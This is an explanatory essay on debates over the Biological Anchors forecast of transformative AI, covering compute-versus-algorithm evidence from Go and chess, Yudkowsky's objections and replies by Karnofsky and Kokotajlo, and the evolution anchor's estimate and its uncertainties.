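Cotra thought a good team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more compute" and matched AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more compute". She was not sure of the exact ratios. She maintained that extra compute can make up for older methods, but she did not defend Yudkowsky's figures of 2 and 8 to 16 as predictions of her model.

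The history of Go gives her some support. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. An early version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and he attributed only one of those stones to its greater compute during play. He put AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, about ten years ahead of that trend.

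Better methods therefore accounted for most of the improvement, which seems to favour Yudkowsky. But Christiano pointed out that people had invested very little in Go before DeepMind, and that AlphaGo took much more engineering effort than any previous attempt. Cotra's definition assumes a team of AlphaGo's size in every year, so part of the apparent jump in methods may be a jump in effort. Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight to make progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. None of these figures shows how much compute the older methods would have needed to catch up.

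### Old and new chess engines

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because people can still run old programs on new hardware. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the researcher Carl Shulman cited experiments of this kind that Christiano had recently commissioned. Shulman thought that in these and other studies, hardware generally accounted for more of the improvement than software.

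Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later engine. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish, which use neural networks, because he wanted to measure only the compute an engine uses while playing, not the compute used to develop it. He reported that with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute.

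Over roughly 20 years, a factor of 50 amounts to one halving every three and a half years, which is slower than the two to three years Cotra assumes for AI methods. A factor of 1,000 in cost is one halving every two years, and Christiano's figure for hardware was well above 1,000, so by this measure hardware mattered more than software.

Christiano said that software looks far more important if the target is the chess performance of 2015, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". An old engine gains less from each further increase in compute. Its performance is still rising at the 1995 level, so a moderate amount of extra compute makes up for the older software, but at the 2015 level the gains are so small that catching up takes an enormous amount.

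Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, wrote down a rough formula for this pattern. Let E be playing strength, C compute and t time, and ignore all constants. Suppose that

E = ln(ln C) + t,

where the first term is the contribution of compute and the second that of better software. If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then E = ln t + t and the rate of improvement is

dE/dt = 1/t + 1.

Compute contributes more to progress than software does before t = 1 and less afterwards. By t = 10, it contributes a tenth as much. Steiner based the formula on a glance at the graph and warned that other problems may scale differently.

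Mark Xu, also in the comments, gave a more general account in which each algorithm improves with more compute up to a point, after which the returns fall off steeply. Newer algorithms use compute more efficiently, but their main advantage may be that they keep improving with much more compute. On this view, a steady trend in efficiency could continue through changes of algorithm, as long as researchers keep finding the next one soon after the hardware for it becomes available.

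Vanessa Kosoy asked Xu what a compute requirement in 2020 terms could mean if 2020 methods hit steep diminishing returns before reaching TAI. She suggested that those methods might never get there without an astronomical amount of compute. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough and reported that Cotra put the chance of that at 50%. This is his account of her view, but 10^35 FLOP is close to the middle of her distribution.

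Nobody had reached TAI-level performance in 2020, so the comparison at the 2015 level of chess is probably the better guide. If the methods of 2020 level off before TAI, the true 2020 compute requirement could be far above Cotra's anchors, and adding compute alone would produce TAI later than her model predicts. But a new method could then reduce the requirement by much more than one halving every two to three years, which would bring TAI sooner. The chess results don't show which effect would be larger.

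## Yudkowsky's argument that the estimate is not a bound at all

The chess comparisons don't show how much extra compute the methods of 2020 would need to reach TAI, or whether any amount would be enough. Yudkowsky's main objection to Bio Anchors is that biology can't settle this either. If he is right, Cotra's 2050 date is neither a median nor a bound. The objection doesn't depend on earlier forecasters having been wrong, although much of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is about history, including Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast and Platt's law, a half-joking rule that people always put strong AI thirty years away.

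### Three quantities and one graph

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge. Let C(t) be the compute available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the compute that AGI requires given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

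C(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Forecasters can graph C(t) fairly well, but nobody has a good measure of K(t), and Yudkowsky thinks people know "almost nothing" about R. Since hardware improves and the requirement falls as knowledge grows, C(t) should eventually reach the requirement, which is enough to predict that AGI will arrive but not when.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Suppose this law is exactly true, and someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190. The ten-point gap would close in 15 years. But that answer depends on the figure of 200, which is a guess, and combining several such guesses into a probability distribution wouldn't make the answer better.

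Cotra's model does include all three quantities, but it replaces R(K(t)) with a 2020 compute requirement that halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky rejects both the starting value and the steady decline, and changing either could move the date substantially. In the earlier example, a requirement of 10^33 FLOP becomes affordable just before 2040. If a breakthrough in 2030 cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000, a project could afford it by about 2032. If 2020 methods actually needed 10^36 FLOP, the date would slip to the late 2040s or beyond.

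Biology supplies one data point, the compute a brain uses, and the brain's design is very different from anything people are likely to build. Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind as capable as a human one with less compute. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do a huge number of things in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. The brain's computation also uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

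All of this concerns what is possible in principle, not how skilled people will be in 2030 or 2050. Yudkowsky thinks the first AGI could use either less compute than a brain or more, and he sees no reason to consider the two equally likely. A forecaster would have to assume they are roughly equally likely to put the median at the brain's level.

### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky also argues that the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. If comparing resource use were a valid method in general, it should work as well for energy as for computation.

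An obvious objection to the energy comparison is that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky replies that they also use computation in very different ways. People can see that the energy comparison is useless because they know how both systems consume energy. They don't know how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will, but he thinks that if they did, they would find the computation comparison just as useless. He concludes that they should expect to abandon it, and should discount it now.

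Karnofsky responds in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* by describing a world in which he would take an interest in a forecast based on power. It would have to meet six conditions:

- Researchers have a reasonable way to measure the power that goes into useful computation, leaving out waste.
- AI systems get systematically better as they use more of this power.
- Their power use has only recently come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
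- They are only now starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution.
- They seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about the time they used as much power as an insect.
- No better measure with the same properties is available.

He thinks computation roughly fits this description and power does not. The last condition also favours computation, because the main reason to want more power would be to compute more. He also finds it more plausible that scientists can match the brain's efficiency in using computation than in using power.

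The list is a good answer to the charge of absurdity because Karnofsky relies on a pattern in which performance improves with a resource and seems to reach animal levels at roughly animal quantities, not just on the fact that brains and AI systems both use that resource. For example, Kokotajlo notes in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) that AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, so playing against it is like playing against a tiny game-playing insect.

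The pattern shows that more compute has helped so far and that AI systems and small animals may not differ wildly in efficiency, but it doesn't show where the threshold for TAI lies. Extending the pattern to humans assumes that the ratio between AI and animal efficiency stays roughly constant over several more orders of magnitude, and that the methods keep improving with scale. Yudkowsky doubts the second assumption most.

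### Two searches for intelligence

In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, alignment researcher Adam Shimi restates the objection in terms of search. Evolution and human researchers both search a space of possible minds, but they take very different paths through it. Researchers, for instance, can have an insight and build on it, which evolution can't. Anyone who predicts the compute needed for one search from the compute needed for the other therefore has to show that the two searches are sufficiently related.

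Another commenter thought the human search for AI was obviously related to the biological search that produced brains. Researchers know about brains and copy from them, the commenter argued, so their search partly follows the biological one. Shimi answered that borrowing ideas from the brain is still a very different process from evolving a brain.

Karnofsky replied that a difference between two processes doesn't refute a guess that the second will need no more compute than the first. This is true, so an objection that would undermine a median estimate can leave a bound intact. But the guess still needs support, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his rests on shared premises and intuitions.

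Vanessa Kosoy states a condition under which a bound would follow even if the two searches had little in common. Her comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* builds on Mark Xu's suggestion that researchers keep finding new algorithms soon after the hardware for them becomes available. Suppose that for any amount of compute, people quickly find the best algorithm within some wide class A. Suppose also, as she adds in a footnote, that evolution can't discover algorithms outside this class. Then the brain's algorithm belongs to A, and

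lowest cost of any algorithm in A ≤ cost of the brain's algorithm.

People will match the brain's performance when they have as much compute as it uses, or sooner if its algorithm isn't the best in the class. They don't have to copy the brain or repeat its history to do this.

Kosoy then asks which biological cost belongs on the right-hand side. Computers had already passed Moravec's estimate of the compute needed to run a brain, without producing human-level AI. The lifetime anchor gives a very early date and the evolution anchor a late one. Cotra puts most of her weight on the neural-network anchors, but Kosoy doesn't see how the condition supports those, since they depend on the scaling laws of artificial networks as well as on the brain. If those networks stop improving, researchers will switch to other algorithms, whose costs may scale completely differently with size.

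These anchors may still be upper limits, but the reason would have to be that something like today's networks works at that scale, which is a claim about machine learning, not biology.

### The exchange on soft upper bounds

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound on the compute needed for human-level intelligence. If it does, the character says, it must provide some information about the true amount.

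Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he considers probably false. He expects that if someone scaled the exact GPT architecture up to the size of a brain and trained it with the techniques of the time, its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, would level off. The result would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". He wrote this in December 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest model in the series.

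If he is right, Cotra's figure estimates the compute needed for a design that doesn't work, so it can't be an upper limit on the compute needed for one that does. He adds that the first successful design might not have the properties her parameters describe. For example, it could include an important component that isn't a neural network.

The Open Philanthropy character then points out that Yudkowsky has also called the 2050 estimate a directional overestimate, meaning that it is predictably too late. He had argued that "knowledge is a ratchet": people rarely forget an efficient way to do something, so the most efficient known way to build AGI keeps improving. The character says this conflicts with his claim that the estimate isn't a bound. If the modelled path, or something very much like it, would work without much more compute than Cotra allows for, then 2050 is a soft upper bound, and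 it is also an overestimate because someone will find a quicker path. If building AI without knowing how the brain works takes far more compute than she allows for, then 2050 isn't a good bound, but it isn't predictably too late either.

Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and makes two separate claims. The first is that the biological estimate tells us very little about when AGI will arrive. The second is that, according to his own separate model, Open Philanthropy's timelines happen to be too long.

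### Whether the revision escapes the dilemma

The two claims are consistent. Suppose someone draws the year 2050 out of a hat, and a friend has good independent reasons to expect AGI by 2035. The friend can say both that 2050 is probably too late and that the draw is no evidence about AI. She can treat 2050 as a soft upper bound because AGI will probably arrive by then, but only her prior beliefs justify that.

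A formula shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the probability that something close to current methods would produce TAI with roughly the compute in Cotra's model. Let a be the probability of TAI by 2050 if that is true, and b the probability if it is false. Then

P(TAI by 2050) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With invented figures of p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the answer is 68%. Most of that comes from the first term, so this forecaster treats 2050 as a soft upper bound largely because she trusts current methods. With p = 0.2, a = 0.8 and b = 0.8, the answer is 80%. This is closer to Yudkowsky's position, in which current methods probably fail but somebody finds better ones in time. A sceptic who agrees with him about current methods but sets b at 0.3 gets 40%, so she would not treat 2050 as even a soft upper bound.

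Yudkowsky's revision therefore avoids the contradiction, but it means the ratchet argument can show that the estimate is too high only if the method the estimate is based on would work. If GPT-like networks never reach AGI at any scale, it doesn't help that they get cheaper every year. His case for earlier dates then depends on b, and he gives readers little to check it with. He declines to name a median year, saying only that his behaviour seems to imply one well before 2050.

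Yudkowsky is also less pessimistic about methods close to current ones than the passage on GPT suggests. Elsewhere in the dialogue he says that AGI might arrive around 2025 by a route some researchers already know, and that Cotra's model would be wrong in that case too. The model would then be wrong as a central estimate but would have held as a soft upper bound, because TAI would have needed less compute than she expected and come earlier.

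After the concession, Yudkowsky offers a substitute for readers who insist on using biology. They can imagine a scale from the compute needed to evolve brains down to the compute needed to run a single brain, with the requirement for AI falling towards the lower end as knowledge grows. He calls this a "clever argument" that might give people who reason badly a slightly better answer. Kokotajlo objects that Bio Anchors already works this way, with the evolution anchor at one end, the lifetime anchor at the other and a requirement that falls over time.

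### Whether something close to GPT would work

Karnofsky accepts that the argument comes down to p. But his "tentative and probably true" premise covers designs close to GPT and allows decades for new techniques and training environments. Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact architecture could therefore be correct without affecting this premise much.

Karnofsky also thinks a complete change of approach is less likely than Yudkowsky does, at least in the next two decades. By 2021, deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and neural networks had been a serious contender for most of the field's history. AI research may have changed direction more often before 2012, but he suspects that was because it was making less progress. He finds it odd to be confident that a new paradigm will dominate by 2040. He complains, with some justice, that Yudkowsky devotes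 little of a long essay to this question.

Kokotajlo sides more firmly with the Open Philanthropy character. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he says the 2050 distribution errs on the late side because the long-horizon anchor is a soft upper bound. He thinks the medium-horizon anchor is also a soft upper bound, which would lower the bound from 10^38 FLOP to roughly 3 × 10^34.

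### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo supports this with *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), published nine months before Yudkowsky's essay. He imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas over the next five years as they did in reality, but DeepMind, which used 10^23 FLOP for AlphaStar, can now use 10^35. He asks how likely TAI would be by the end of 2020.

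The question turns the usual one around. Forecasters normally imagine a technology and estimate the compute it needs. Kokotajlo fixes the compute at 10^35 FLOP, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor, and asks what people could build with it. He describes five projects:

| Project | What it would do with up to 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Enlarge AlphaStar to the size of a human brain and train it on 30,000 video games, along with text, images and video |
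| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a GPT with 10^17 parameters, then let it use tools and call copies of itself to break up large tasks |
| Crystal Nights | Evolve intelligent creatures in a simulated world, with shortcuts unavailable to nature |
| Skunkworks | Combine very detailed engineering simulations with automated search for better designs |
| Neuromorph | Simulate brains based loosely on a scan, and keep adjusting the simulation until it learns |

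The budget for Neuromorph shows how much compute this is. A detailed brain simulation needs about 10^17 FLOP/s, so simulating one brain for a year takes roughly 10^25 FLOP. The project could test 100,000 brains for a year each, choose the best settings, and repeat this 100,000 times.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of TAI at 90%, and says it would be 99% if he didn't allow for other people's views and his own blind spots. He reads Cotra's distribution as implying about 50%. Even an estimate of 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years, to around 2040.

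The thought experiment is a stronger reply to Yudkowsky than it may seem, because only one of the projects has to work for the bound to hold. If a GPT's loss levels off, Amp(GPT-7) probably fails and OmegaStar may fail too, but the other three don't depend on scaling language models.

It is much weaker as evidence that any of the projects would succeed. One reviewer complained that the examples describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the results. Skunkworks, for instance, would use more compute for simulations, but its description doesn't explain what this would make possible. Another commenter calculated that applying the Neuromorph procedure to a roundworm with 302 neurons should cost about $3, and asked why nobody seemed to have made a convincing digital worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard to simulate because their genes might specify each neuron separately.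 But the lack of a digital worm suggests that a lack of knowledge can be the obstacle even when compute is almost free, which is Yudkowsky's point about R(K).

Kokotajlo later lowered his answer to 80%, partly because the scaling laws might break, as Yudkowsky went on to predict.

### The saturation prediction

The experiment Yudkowsky described in his claim about GPT still can't be run, although that claim is easier to compare with later events than most of his claims about Bio Anchors. Even with short horizons, a brain-sized network in Cotra's model needs tens of thousands of times more training compute than was affordable in 2025 according to her trends. Better algorithms can't close the gap, because his prediction concerns the exact architecture and techniques of 2021.

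Yudkowsky clearly meant it to apply more broadly, as a reason to doubt that adding compute would keep producing better results. On that reading, GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first test. In an interview a few weeks later, he said GPT-4 was in some ways slightly beyond where he had thought the paradigm would go.

Later events give him some support. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that AI companies kept scaling up their models after GPT-4, but capabilities improved less than before. From about autumn 2024, the companies turned to post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on text. His account fits the idea that the original training method had begun to give diminishing returns near GPT-4's level. It doesn't show that the loss had levelled off, since a model's predictions can keep improving slowly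 while users notice little difference.

Newport's title turned out to be too pessimistic. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, especially in mathematics and programming. The 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten calls the premises of Bio Anchors "impressively correct" and counts the report's confidence in scaling among its successes. Yudkowsky's prediction was badly wrong if read as a ceiling for AI systems built around GPT-like networks. Whether it was also wrong about GPT itself depends on what counts as the same method.

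### Reasoning training and tool use

Reasoning training and tool use account for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its successors. In reasoning training, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and is rewarded when the result is correct. With tool use, a model can write a command, have another program run it, and read the output.

Written reasoning helps GPT models get around a known limit on how many serial steps they can perform per token. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of serial steps, perhaps 200, even if a person spent hours writing the passage. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* gives arithmetic as an example. However long developers retrain GPT-3, some calculations will need more internal steps than it can perform at once. But the network can build on what it has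 already written. At 200 steps per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 200,000 serial steps without any change to the architecture.

The success of these systems doesn't refute Yudkowsky's literal prediction, because they use a different method. He was describing a GPT trained to predict text, and reasoning training changes what the network learns to do. A program that runs code is also the kind of component he had in mind when he suggested that the first AGI might not be a neural network throughout.

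Reasoning models should count as the same method for the purposes of the bound. Cotra's definition of the 2020 compute requirement gives a good team two to five years to develop new techniques, and reasoning models appeared within that time. The basic ideas were also available early. Amp(GPT-7), a hypothetical system Kokotajlo described in March 2021, could search the web, click on links and divide a problem among copies of itself. Karnofsky's phrase "something not too far off" naturally describes a GPT with these additions. Even Yudkowsky wrote that better versions of mixture of experts, a technique that combines many smaller networks, would be "very much within the deep learning paradigm", and reasoning training arguably departs no further from it.

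In the same passage he warned that a modest change within the paradigm could still make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it improved efficiency fast enough. Reasoning models partly support his warning, because they use much of their compute while answering questions and her formula counts only training. If that lets developers reach TAI with less training than she expected, her central estimate was too high, but a soft upper bound allows for this kind of error. The bound would fail only if the extended methods also leveled off before reaching TAI. The systems of 2026 show that any such plateau lies well beyond GPT-4, but they don't rule one out.

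## How the evolution estimate is calculated and whether it is an upper limit

The neural-network anchors can't be upper limits if networks like today's stop improving before TAI, because each anchor depends on such a network working at some size. The evolution anchor doesn't depend on this. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error, so the computation it took might be an upper limit on how much people need, whatever methods they use. Cotra estimates that computation at about 10^41 FLOP. Whether this estimate works as a limit depends on what it leaves out and on how well people can search compared with evolution.

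### Three numbers and their errors

The estimate is a single multiplication:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to the time when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down to 10^16. She bases the number of animals alive at any moment on nematodes, tiny worms with a present population of 10^20 to 10^22. She assigns each worm 10,000 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per second for each of the roughly 7,500 synapses in the nematode C. elegans.

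Larger brains can be left out because nematodes account for most of the computation over the whole period. By her figures, the seven billion people alive in 2020 perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, not far below the 10^25 FLOP/s of all nematodes. But people have been this numerous only very recently, whereas she thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed similar. Astral Codex Ten assumes 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each and gets the same total of 10^25 FLOP/s.

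A tenfold error in any one input changes the answer to 10^40 or 10^42, and tenfold errors in the same direction in all three change it to 10^38 or 10^44. The duration is very unlikely to be ten times too short, since neurons would then be about three billion years old, roughly five times as old as the first animals. The worm population is uncertain by a factor of ten either way even today, and nobody knows how many worms there were 500 million years ago. The operations per animal are the hardest to estimate, because the number depends on how much of what a neuron does counts as computation.

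Cotra says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. Its distribution combines her uncertainty about the inputs with a further adjustment, which has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and leans towards smaller requirements. The median stays near 10^41 FLOP, the number people quote as a limit, so half of the anchor's probability is above that number. She gives the anchor a weight of 10% and keeps another 10% for requirements beyond anything the anchors predict, so her model implies at least a 15% chance that 10^41 FLOP would not be enough with 2020 methods. She could see someone defending 25% instead of 10% for requirements beyond all the anchors, but not 50% or more.

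### An earlier count from insects

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the same quantity eight years earlier in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), starting from insects. They assumed there are 10^19 insects, generously gave each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. The compute needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is.

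In "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer performing 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. Cotra's figure is a total rather than a rate, so to compare the two we multiply this range by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, which gives 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

The low end of 10^31 FLOP/s doesn't match their own inputs. Their least computationally demanding kind of simulation takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, so simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed takes 10^34 FLOP/s. The corrected totals are as follows.

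| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Total for a billion years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic model of each neuron's electrical activity | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Cotra's figure of 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is just below this range. It works out to about 33 FLOP/s for each of the 302 neurons in C. elegans, less than the very simple model needs.

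Yudkowsky's critique of Bio Anchors mentions a third figure, 10^43. He attributes it to a character called Somebody, who stands for a person he remembers arguing with in about 2006. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky suspects that this person also meant the figure as a soft upper bound. He thinks it is reasonable to reject 10^43 as a median, but not to call it irrelevant. An Astral Codex Ten article later mistakenly gave 10^43 for Cotra's anchor, though it gives 10^41 elsewhere.

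### The premises of the upper-limit argument

The argument for a limit goes like this:

1. Natural selection, a blind process, produced human intelligence with about 10^41 FLOP.
2. People can search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did.
3. So people need no more than about 10^41 FLOP to produce it.

A limit on TAI also depends on human-level intelligence being enough to transform the world, which Ahuja and Schmidt list among the anchor's assumptions in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. In this review, a 2023 project that they later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they collect the main criticisms of the estimate and try to quantify each.

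There are good reasons to accept premise 2. Evolution changes genomes at random and keeps whatever survives, whereas gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. People can also choose what to select for, while Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it favours a bigger brain only if the benefit outweighs the extra energy and slower growth. Cotra adds that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can easily die by accident.

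Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting Cotra's figure by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, a tenth of what a dollar could buy in 2020, so a saving that large makes sense only if evolution used far more computation than she thinks.

Existing AI systems give some idea of how much less computation people might need than evolution did. Training AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP, which evolution would perform in about a hundredth of a second at Cotra's estimated rate. Cotra says that if people were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison for GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about two seconds of evolution.

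These comparisons overstate how well people search from scratch. GPT-4 learned from human-written text, so it could draw on the results of evolution without repeating it. But AI developers have that text, and premise 2 is about what they can do in practice. The comparisons are also weaker because a system that plays StarCraft or writes essays may lack whatever made human intelligence hard to evolve.

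Jennifer Lin, another critic whose work Ahuja and Schmidt review, questions premise 2 itself. Evolution may have searched a much larger range of designs than AI researchers do. Brains combine forward and backward signals in complicated ways, and their structure can change during an animal's life, whereas the structure of a typical network in 2020 was fixed before training. Searching efficiently doesn't help if none of the designs searched would work. Lin doesn't estimate how much this would add to the requirement. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary methods are so inefficient that the anchor's weight should fall from 10% to 3%.

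### The cost of a world to live in

The sum in premise 1 covers only the computation done inside brains. A worm also needs soil to crawl through, things to eat and predators to avoid. These already existed in nature, but someone who reruns evolution on a computer has to simulate them, which takes additional computation.

The compute needed to simulate an environment depends almost entirely on the kind of world being simulated. Ahuja and Schmidt take two examples from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. Running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a detailed simulation of the Earth's atmosphere takes about 4 × 10^13. Over all of evolutionary history, Minecraft would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the atmosphere simulation 4 × 10^29, at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total.

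But a single copy of Minecraft gives one player a world to explore, and Cotra's count has 10^21 animals alive at once. If each animal needed as much computation for its surroundings as one copy of the game, the environment alone would cost

5 × 10^11 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 5 × 10^48 FLOP,

which is more than ten million times the cost of the brains. This is surely too much for a worm, most of whose surroundings it can't perceive. Still, the environment could cost almost nothing or swamp everything else, depending on how many animals can share a world and how finely the world responds to them.

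A calculation by the blogger Meandering Moose is at the far end of the range. It starts with 10^10 people made of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows 1 FLOP per atom per second. The total over 10^16 seconds is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt find the factor of a million arbitrary and think 1 FLOP per atom is far too low, because a simulation has to track how atoms affect one another.

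These are all estimates of the computation needed to copy nature, which premise 2 doesn't require. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is one that imitates nature as closely as possible. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and leave out fast reflexes and most of vision. It could also test an animal's abilities without simulating its entire life. They rule out giving the simulated minds robot bodies in the real world as a shortcut, because robots operate in real time and important steps might take millions of years.

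Karnofsky has a different reason to expect that simulating the environment would take little compute. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he guesses that most of what made the human environment interesting and challenging came from competition with other people. If so, developers could have AI systems compete with one another and ignore details such as how people once found food. He expects this to take a lot of compute, but most of it would go to running the competitors' brains, which the evolution anchor already includes.

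His suggestion fits what is known about games, where opponents of similar strength can keep a learner improving even though the rules never change. It's less clear that competition alone would lead to general intelligence. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years, and only one lineage built computers. A world that is too simple might reward a narrow trick, and competitors could keep improving at it without learning anything else.

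### How much detail is enough

Even for the brains alone, the total depends on how detailed the model is. In the table above, modeling detailed individual neurons instead of groups of neurons raises the total by about ten orders of magnitude. Estimates for a single human brain vary about as much, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s according to Ahuja and Schmidt.

Cotra acknowledges that counting only neurons may leave out some of evolution's computation. The total may need to include cells that processed information before true neurons evolved. For early animals with only a few neurons, simulating the effects of DNA properly could take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She allows for these possibilities with what she calls an "easy fudge", leaving the anchor at 10^41 even though she thinks people could easily improve on evolution.

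Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world in which human-level intelligence could evolve, and gave up after about 15 hours. They couldn't tell how much of the planet to include or which long periods of history they could skip. A smaller world has fewer habitats and fewer mutations, and faster climate changes might or might not make up for that. They also noticed that any answer would rest on guesses about intelligence, which the evolution anchor was supposed to avoid by starting from something that really happened.

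The objection to the level of detail is therefore weaker against 10^41 as an upper limit than as a measurement. Engineers don't need to reproduce a neuron's chemistry if something simpler works as well, and artificial neural networks already perform many tasks with units far simpler than real neurons. To challenge the limit, a critic would have to argue that human intelligence depends on some part of the chemistry that nothing requiring less computation can replace.

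### One success and the failures nobody sees

Even if the count is right and Earth produced intelligence with 10^41 FLOP, Earth may have been lucky. A species can only wonder about its origins on a planet where intelligence evolved, so every species that does so will find that intelligence evolved at least once on its planet, however rarely that happens. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way people come to see the evidence determines what they see.

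Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In the first, Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human ones, and intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the second, Hard Intelligence, evolving intelligence takes so much luck that it happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The two cases would look the same to observers on a planet where intelligence evolved.

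The effect on the anchor is easy to calculate. If a run on the scale of Earth succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

10^41 ÷ p FLOP.

If evolution had a one-in-a-million chance of producing human-level intelligence, the expected compute would be 10^47 FLOP. Under Hard Intelligence, it would be 10^1041 FLOP. Premise 1 would still be historically true, but it would not imply that people could expect the same result from the same compute.

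How much to worry about this depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. If you wake up in one of the first ten rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. So if you are in one of those rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails then starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms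 makes them equally likely.

The choice between self-sampling and self-indication also matters a great deal for evolution. With self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favor Non-hard Intelligence over Hard Intelligence, because in both cases all evolved observers live on planets where intelligence evolved. With self-indication, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times more likely, since it would produce that many more observers like us. That would settle the question in its favor almost regardless of what biologists discover, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to such a strong conclusion. Self-indication still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, so it doesn't imply that intelligence would evolve on every Earth-like planet.

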